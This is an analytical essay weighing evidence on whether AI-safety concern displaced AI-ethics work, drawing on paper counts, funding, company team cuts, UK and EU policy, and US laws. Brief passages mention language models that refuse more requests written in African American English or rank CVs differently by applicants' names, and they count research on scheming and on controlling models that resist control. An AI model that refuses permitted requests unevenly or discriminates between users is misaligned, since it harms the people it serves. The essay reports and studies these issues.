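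A count of stories about present harms would depend heavily on how the researcher classified stories about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. Philip Ball's Prospect article on Coxon cited Bender, and Goodman's article on AI chief executives quoted Gebru. Both gave an ethics advocate space she might not have had in a quieter month. The warnings would seem to have helped the ethics community if these articles were counted as coverage of present harms, and to have hurt it if they were counted as coverage of extinction.

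A better approach would be to record what each article covers. A paragraph on how hiring software rejects applicants would count as attention to present harms wherever it appeared, and a quotation saying that extinction is a distraction would not. By that measure, the harms that ethics advocates study could receive less coverage even as the advocates appeared in the news more often, because reporters were asking them about extinction.

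## Evidence from research papers and grants

Research papers are easier to count than news coverage because conferences publish lists of what they accept. Silva and Oduro used those lists to test whether research on racial harm had grown along with research on AI safety. They analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning or language technology and three on AI ethics.

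A language model used each paper's title and abstract to label it as safety, ethics, reliability (for example, making an image classifier cope with blurred photographs) or none of these. A related model then checked the 8,374 papers labelled safety or ethics and removed those that mentioned the subject only in passing, leaving 6,408. The table gives their counts and shares calculated from their yearly totals.

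| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Everything else, including reliability | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |

Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023, when there were still only 160. There were 580 in 2024 and more than twice as many in 2025, when safety overtook ethics for the first time. Silva and Oduro write that ethics stayed "between 5% and 7%" of accepted papers, though its share in 2020 was slightly lower, at 4.6%. Since then, that share has risen by about a third, and the number of ethics papers has almost quadrupled.

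Ethics does less well at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish. In 2025 these accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers, or 6.4% and 4.2% of their total. Silva and Oduro show the earlier ethics shares only as a line on a graph, but their other figures imply that the seven conferences accepted between 180 and 318 ethics papers in 2020, since there were 318 in all and the three ethics conferences accepted only 138 papers. Even from 318, the number would have more than doubled by 2025.

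The level therefore did not fall, but the share seems to have risen and then slipped. Silva and Oduro's totals imply that ethics made up about 3% of papers at these seven conferences in 2020 to 2022 and about 5% in 2023 and 2024, then dropped to 4.2%. The first two figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages. The drop came just as work on safety began to grow rapidly, which is when the distraction claim would predict it.

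### Research on racial harm

Silva and Oduro say that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics, but that ethics researchers did not retreat to their own conferences. Their main finding is that research on racial harm did not spread to the places where safety researchers publish.

Ethics papers that focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, about as fast as ethics papers in general. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of the papers in the collection. The other seven conferences published 97% of the safety papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names black communities. Several studies found that attempts to make language models less toxic, or to detect hate speech, harm people who write in African American English. These papers nearly always describe the harm as a problem of ethics rather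 than safety.

Silva and Oduro also suggest how safety might influence what other researchers do. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that say which dangers would make them hold back a model. Most list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. The frameworks determine which tests people build, and those tests affect which research can get funding and publication. Safety could plausibly displace ethics this way even if nobody reads about extinction. But the study measures only what researchers published, and race-focused papers made up between 5% and 7% of ethics papers every year, before and after the first frameworks appeared in 2023.

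### How the definition of safety affects the counts

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in the company frameworks. It covers making highly capable systems follow human intentions, understanding how they work, and protecting them against misuse. They classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem with advanced models.

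Under Silva and Oduro's labelling rules, a study of whether a chatbot insults black users would usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. They acknowledge that these rules partly explain why they found no safety paper that names black communities. As a check, they recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its label, and only three of the 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence of a real divide, but it shows only how researchers describe their work, not whether the work could help make AI safer.

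The definition of safety also affects when safety overtook ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that included robustness and explainability. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones for roughly the same years, which makes the two fields almost equal over the whole period. Silva and Oduro compared labels for 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. Their model's labels matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. The finding that ethics research grew is therefore fairly secure, but the number of safety papers depends heavily on whose definition is used.

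Even the narrow definition of safety covers much more than catastrophic risk. Three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to follow human intentions. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling models that might resist control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. That is too few for papers about extinction to be crowding out work on bias at these conferences.

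That figure is probably too low. Each paper is counted under one main subject, so a red-teaming paper that tests whether a model will help make a bioweapon is not among the 28. The collection also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. And many people study interpretability because they fear losing control of AI, even if they don't mention this in their abstracts.

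The count also misses some work on race because it covers only titles and abstracts. It would miss a safety paper that reports, only in the body, that a model refuses requests more often when they are written in African American English. The model used for the count also missed abstracts that implied a black community without naming one, for example by referring to dark-skinned patients.

Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different company, label a sample of the papers. One of the researchers then judged the 131 cases where the two models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96. The original model did worst at the initial sorting, where it was wrong in 18 of 30 disputed cases, always by keeping an irrelevant paper. The second reading was meant to remove such papers. These errors could inflate a count, but they cannot plausibly account for a 38-fold increase.

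### Whether safety papers replaced ethics papers

Paper counts, like the invented figures for hearings, can support either side, depending on what they are compared with. If ethics had kept its 2020 share, the ten conferences would have accepted about 923 ethics papers in 2025. They accepted 290 more than that, which looks like spillover. But if the seven machine-learning and language conferences had kept ethics at about 5% of their papers, they would have accepted about 985 ethics papers instead of 836, which looks like displacement. The counts don't show which comparison is right.

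The conferences were not short of space, as they accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The combined share of safety and ethics rose from 5.1% to 12.4%, so over the whole period safety gained share from other subjects, not from ethics. Researchers' time is more limited, because a doctoral student who spends a year studying jailbreaks cannot spend that year studying hiring software.

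*Whose fairness? (2026)*, a review of 692 papers on bias in AI, offers some support for the distraction claim. The number of papers per year in the review rose from 53 in 2021 to 145 in 2023, then almost stopped growing, with 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Safety research multiplied in those last two years. This pattern is consistent with students starting to choose safety over bias research.

The plateau in bias research could also mean that the field had finished adjusting to ChatGPT. The review links the earlier surge to the spread of large language models, and notes that research on bias in medical AI stayed steady throughout. A single event can cause a jump in papers that isn't repeated every year. The review also covers only bias, whereas Silva and Oduro's ethics papers include subjects such as privacy, copyright and labour. The plateau is therefore a reason to look for people who switched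 fields, but not evidence that they did.

Finding researchers who left ethics for safety would require following authors over time, and no study seems to have done this. Roytburg and Miller's figure for researchers who have worked in both fields does not separate those who left ethics for safety from those who went the other way or who do both.

The counts also bear on the reverse claim, that concern about present harms distracts from research on catastrophic risk. In 2020 there were nine ethics papers for every safety paper, and ethics had its own established conferences. Safety research still grew afterward, though it might have grown sooner without that concern.

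### Who pays for each concern

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between ethics and safety partly as a struggle over scarce funding. They also say the two communities have different funding sources, which makes the struggle harder to explain.

Large American foundations have been the main funders of work on present harms. Ford and MacArthur were funding AI ethics organisations before the extinction warnings of 2023 and continued afterwards. The Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, all received major grants that year, at least some of them well after the spring. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, though, so these grants rule out only an immediate collapse in funding.

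On 1 November 2023, ten foundations announced a joint initiative on AI in the public interest. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* says they were contributing more than $200 million to reduce harm from AI and promote responsible uses. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says the foundations were "already investing" that amount, and the Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also describes it as money they had invested. The announcement shows that the foundations were still interested in present harms just after the extinction warnings, but it doesn't show that they had increased their giving.

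A larger commitment followed in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme by ten foundations, six of which had taken part in the 2023 initiative. It covers democracy, education, culture, work and security. Not all of this money is for AI ethics as the field usually defines it. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited community groups to apply for $10 million, but only for projects on education, work, or the arts and humanities. A group that investigates police algorithms would probably not have qualified. The programme has also funded more familiar organisations, including the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil-society groups and received $500,000.

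Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest known donor to AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Other safety funders have also grown. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure.

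| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur | Over $200 million, with no period given | Present harms and uses in the public interest |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | AI safety |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | AI safety |
| October 2025 | Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |
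| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | AI safety |
| 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned | Health, jobs, communities and "AI resilience" |

Humanity AI's $500 million, spread evenly over five years, comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what one safety funder expected to commit in 2026. The true gap is uncertain because foundations also support work on present harms outside the programme, and some of the $500 million may go through grants they would have made anyway. But safety money has clearly grown much faster, so the share that goes to present harms has almost certainly fallen. We don't know whether the amount has fallen, because none of these announcements gives yearly totals for present harms.

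### Whether any funder switched

None of these funders says it took money from one concern to pay for the other, and Coefficient Giving's history makes a direct transfer unlikely. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health, including work on malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. If they had never worried about AI, they would probably have spent more on malaria or kept the money longer. Loi and colleagues cited the funder's $336 million for safety research to argue that talk of extinction diverts resources, but that money would probably not have gone to AlgorithmWatch or similar groups otherwise.

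Safety funding could still hurt ethics by drawing people away from it, even if no funder changes what it supports. A student interested in how AI affects society may find ten fellowships in safety for every one in ethics, and choose safety. A university may hire a safety researcher because they bring a grant. This is a more serious possibility than a foundation dropping its work on bias, because Coefficient Giving spends some of its money specifically on attracting people to safety. The shift would also appear in individual researchers' publication records, which is another reason to study those records.

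Competition for money is more likely where one organisation funds both ethics and safety, and the OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that its work on AI resilience will cover model safety, protection for young users and preparation for biological threats. The foundation also plans grants to address AI's effects on jobs. In 2024 it gave only about $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research on controlling very advanced systems. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations.

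In a budget like this, an extra programme on bioweapons could take money from one for teenagers who use chatbots. But the budget is growing so fast that both could expand for years, and either may lose more money to medicine than to the other. In October 2025 the foundation pledged a combined $25 billion to health and AI resilience. When Observer's article appeared in March 2026, the foundation had not yet published details of its grant programmes, so outsiders could not tell how it would divide the money.

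Governments also fund both. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for its taskforce on the most advanced AI models. Two months later, its research funding agency put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a university-led network whose work includes fairness and accountability. The safety taskforce received about three times as much, but the government evidently did not think it had to choose between them. Without the taskforce, it might have given the network more or spent the £100 million on something unrelated to AI.

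### Cuts to ethics teams and public grants

Companies have cut ethics teams since 2022, and critics sometimes mention these cuts alongside the rise of AI safety. The reasons reported at the time were mostly commercial. In November 2022, Elon Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff, including most of Rumman Chowdhury's ethics team, and said the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team once had about 30 members, but a reorganisation the previous autumn had reduced it to about seven. At a meeting after that reorganisation, a Microsoft vice-president told staff that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI and said that its overall investment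 in such work had grown.

Both companies made these cuts before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, so the public alarm over extinction that spring cannot have caused them. Pressure to release products has hurt safety teams too. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

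A company could still find it easier to dismiss people who study bias if it can point to a safety team. That would be hard to detect from outside, because a company has no reason to announce it. Internal budgets or messages might reveal it, but the public accounts of the Twitter and Microsoft cuts describe concerns about money and speed.

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began to cancel grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. It named work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation, which AI ethics researchers also study. The decision followed from the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes and to what it regarded as censorship, and nobody at the agency said the money was needed for research on extinction risk from AI.

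These cancellations will make later paper counts harder to interpret. Researchers had probably done much of the work for the 2025 conferences before April, so most of the effect should appear from 2026 onwards. Silva and Oduro warn that researchers may be tempted to abandon work on racism while anything associated with diversity is under attack. Others may keep doing the same research but describe it as safety or alignment, which would raise the safety count without any change in subject. If the number of ethics papers falls in the next few years while the number of safety papers keeps growing, safety will seem to have displaced ethics, even if the US government caused the decline.

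## Evidence from laws and government programmes

Governments cut or delay work on present harms for many reasons, as the National Science Foundation's cancelled grants illustrate. Some measure against catastrophic risk is often moving forward at the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the cut or delay.

### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme lists four roundtables on risk. Three covered misuse in biological and cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth combined election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

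Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital-rights groups. The letter described the summit as "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation", and said that millions of people already faced harm from AI, such as being fired by an algorithm or judged by their postcode when applying for a loan. It argued that dealing with such harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

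The complaint about who attended was only partly fair. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. But the TUC said the government had denied unions and wider civil society proper representation.

Before the summit, the UK government explained in its introduction that the narrow focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. It considered these risks best handled by existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by individual countries. There is some sense in this, because Britain can act alone to stop one of its police forces from using a biased algorithm but can't stop a foreign company from releasing a dangerous model.

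The roundtables at the UK's AI Safety Summit did discuss present harms. According to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the fourth group used the safety community's vocabulary, calling AI's effects "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out in future. In its closing statement, the UK government ranked misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also concluded that the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront.

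Fear of catastrophe clearly shaped the agenda of the UK government's AI summit. In a speech reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be so serious that the summit had to address it.

It is less clear what would have happened without that fear. Sunak would probably have held no summit at all, rather than one with four roundtables on discrimination. Present harms got a small share of the summit, but it reduced the attention they received only if preparing for it took ministers and officials away from work on bias at home. Sunak also said in the speech that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, but the reason he gave was a presumption in favour of innovation, which applied to both kinds of risk.

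### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Around the time of the summit, Sunak's government turned its taskforce on advanced models into the AI Safety Institute. Fear of catastrophe had led to the institute's creation, but on paper its work also covered present harms. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing models: capabilities that could help attackers, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, invasions of privacy and systemic discrimination.

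That changed on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

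Kyle (2025) defended the new name in *Monday 24th February 2025*, a written statement to Parliament, saying that it better reflected priorities the team had always had and that the team's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. This doesn't quite contradict the founding paper, since a subject can be one of four priorities without being central. But in 2023 the government had listed bias among the things the institute would test for, and in 2025 it ruled bias out as a focus.

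The AI Security Institute works on some present harms as well as possible future ones. Kyle gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes that people already suffer, such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute also kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, and Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might one day come "from the models themselves". The examples the institute currently gives of its research include alignment, control, cyberattacks and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias.

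The stated reasons were security, crime and economic growth. The press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with calls for governments to be less risk-averse about AI. That week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Pairing "bias" with "freedom of speech" probably helped distance the UK institute from a dispute that American conservatives cared about.

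Kyle would hardly have removed "safety", the safety community's own word, from the name if fear of extinction had driven the change. Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the political hostility to the word partly on its association with ethics, so each community can see the renaming as a loss caused by the other.

Security risks and catastrophic risks overlap, however, since an engineered virus could be both a weapon and a cause of mass death. If the institute moved staff from bias to biological weapons, it shifted them from a present harm to a catastrophic risk, whatever the government called it. Records of who worked on what before and after February 2025 would show whether it did, but the official documents on the renaming don't include them.

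### What became of the work on bias

Both the Bletchley organisers and Kyle said that other parts of government would deal with bias, a claim that is easier to check than their motives. For several years the main body dealing with bias was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded in 2018. The government later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit without changing its remit, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament.

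| Date | Change | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Ministers disbanded the centre's advisory board | Computer Weekly gives none, and says it happened quietly |
| January 2025 | The department split the unit among three of its teams | To put specialists closer to the people adopting AI |
| March 2025 | The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme on bias, ended | Its four projects had finished |
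| May 2026 | The department redirected work on ethics guidance | To speed up the replacement of old computer systems |

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced the split three weeks before Kyle renamed the institute. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the department called replacing old systems "our most urgent task". None of the reasons given mentions catastrophic risk. Some of the work continued. The Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) describes outside experts advising teams on AI tutoring for schoolchildren, partly to make sure the tutoring is fair.

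The government's funding for the AI Security Institute is far larger than its funding for the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle cited the challenge as a sign that his department was dealing with discrimination, but the scheme closed about a month later. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that the scheme gave out just over £465,000. One of its projects found that language models ranked almost identical CVs differently when only the names changed, and that the preferred group varied with the job. The department's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* allots the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year, which is about 130 times the fairness scheme's total.

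This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out the £31 million for Responsible AI UK and whatever regulators spend on tackling discrimination. But it still weakens the assurance that existing processes were dealing with present harms.

The gap is likely to grow. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, close to the centre of government, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October the government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a laboratory to track biological threats. The announcement followed security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these incidents may have persuaded ministers more than forecasts of extinction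 did.

More funding has not led to many binding rules. That month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protection against advanced systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The institute is best known for its work on present harms, but here it was asking for firmer rules on dangerous models.

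### The European omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit, separately from general-purpose models. The rules on high-risk uses matter most to the ethics community. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the omnibus postponed those to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned.

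Worry about extinction doesn't explain why hiring-software companies should get 16 more months to comply. The delay looks like displacement because it applies to the rules on present harms and not to those on the most advanced models, but the two parts of the law were not equally ready. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and the standards bodies were running late, while a code of practice for general-purpose models had been ready since July 2025. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a drive to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive.

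The Act's drafting history also counts against displacement. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, was mostly about high-risk uses and did not deal with general-purpose models. After ChatGPT, legislators added rules for those models and required the makers of the most powerful ones to assess "systemic risks". They also kept the high-risk rules and required some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. A group of members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act answered the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter with their own call for action, though they distanced themselves from its more alarming claims. The letter may therefore have helped speed up a law that mostly concerned present harms.

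The general-purpose rules also require developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, so they cover more than catastrophe. The omnibus added a measure against present harms, a ban on using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

If one kind of work displaced the other, it most likely did so by taking staff time. The Commission's AI Office helped produce the code for general-purpose models roughly on schedule, while the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which uses count as high-risk. If the office moved lawyers from the guidelines to the code, work on catastrophic risk delayed work on present harms. But the standards would still have been late, so the high-risk duties might have been delayed anyway.

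### President Biden's executive order

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that addressed both concerns. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it required agencies to tell landlords, federal contractors and the administrators of public benefits how to avoid discrimination by algorithm. Other sections dealt with fraud, privacy, deepfakes and the treatment of workers. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that fears of extinction were distracting legislators from existing harms, called the order "quite comprehensive".

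The order is strong evidence against the claim that governments will ignore present harms once they take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In March 2024 the White House budget office followed it with a rule requiring agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights unless they put safeguards in place by December.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is weaker evidence that the alarm about AI that year helped efforts to address present harms. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and in February 2023 Biden had ordered agencies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Both came before the open letter and the statement on extinction, so much of the order's civil-rights section might have appeared without them, perhaps in a longer or stronger form.

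President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The revocation ended both the reporting duty for large models and the instructions on discrimination. In June his administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute. Neither the ethics community nor the safety community gained from the other's loss, and hostility to regulation explains both losses.

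### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted down the ban later that year. The ban covered "artificial intelligence models" and "automated decision systems", so it threatened both Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination and the bills on catastrophic risk then before legislators in California and New York.

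People who rarely campaign together opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did more than 100 organisations, including civil-rights groups and trade unions. Advocates of rules on catastrophic risk also lobbied against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a compromise but abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. She then proposed the amendment that removed the ban.

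In this case, work on present harms seems to have helped efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. Blackburn's objections were about children and singers whose voices AI can copy, but the vote also left California free to pass SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, that September. This is evidence against the view that attention to present harms holds back action on extinction. But the two sides had a shared interest because both had laws under threat. They may still compete in other cases, such as over a new agency's budget. State AI laws also remained under threat after the vote, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

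Conclusions about California depend heavily on the cutoff date. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have prevented employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Anyone writing that October could have argued that safety was displacing ethics, since the state had enacted a law on hypothetical disasters and done nothing for people fired by algorithm. But Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it placed broad restrictions on employers, including those using harmless tools.

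In September 2026 California adopted a law on dismissals decided by AI alone, and another on AI auditing. The first addresses a harm named in the letter against the Bletchley summit. Jacob Coxon's warning spread around the world that month, but it can't have had much effect on either law. California's legislature finishes its regular business at the end of August in election years, so legislators had settled the text of both before Coxon resigned.

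### Counting bills and hearings

A count of all bills or hearings would be better evidence than famous examples. But tallies of AI legislation usually include every bill that mentions AI, and nobody seems to have published separate counts of bills or hearings on present harms and on catastrophic risk that cover a long enough period to test whether attention to one displaces attention to the other.

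The smaller counts vary with the event chosen. Catastrophic subjects took up three of the four risk roundtables at Bletchley but only one of Chuck Schumer's nine Senate forums in autumn 2023, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and the labelling of AI content. Bills are easy to introduce, though, and most never get out of committee. The Take It Down Act did become law, in May 2025, and made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes.

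Counting bills would exaggerate the attention that present harms receive, because state legislators often write separate short bills on deepfakes in elections and deepfake pornography, whereas a bill on catastrophic risk tends to be a single long one. Counting only laws would miss the hours spent on bills that failed. A better method would classify each clause, record how far it got, and compare legislatures that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. Colorado, for example, passed its discrimination law in 2024 without a major bill on catastrophe, but later postponed the law under pressure from businesses.

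Until someone does this, a handful of cases can disprove only sweeping claims. Biden's order shows that a government can act on both concerns at once, and Bletchley shows that fear of catastrophe can decide what ministers discuss. The cases can't show how often one concern displaces the other, because people remember and argue about the most striking ones. Three of them also aren't independent tests, because Trump's return to office ended Biden's order, encouraged opponents of state laws, and probably influenced the choice of words in London.
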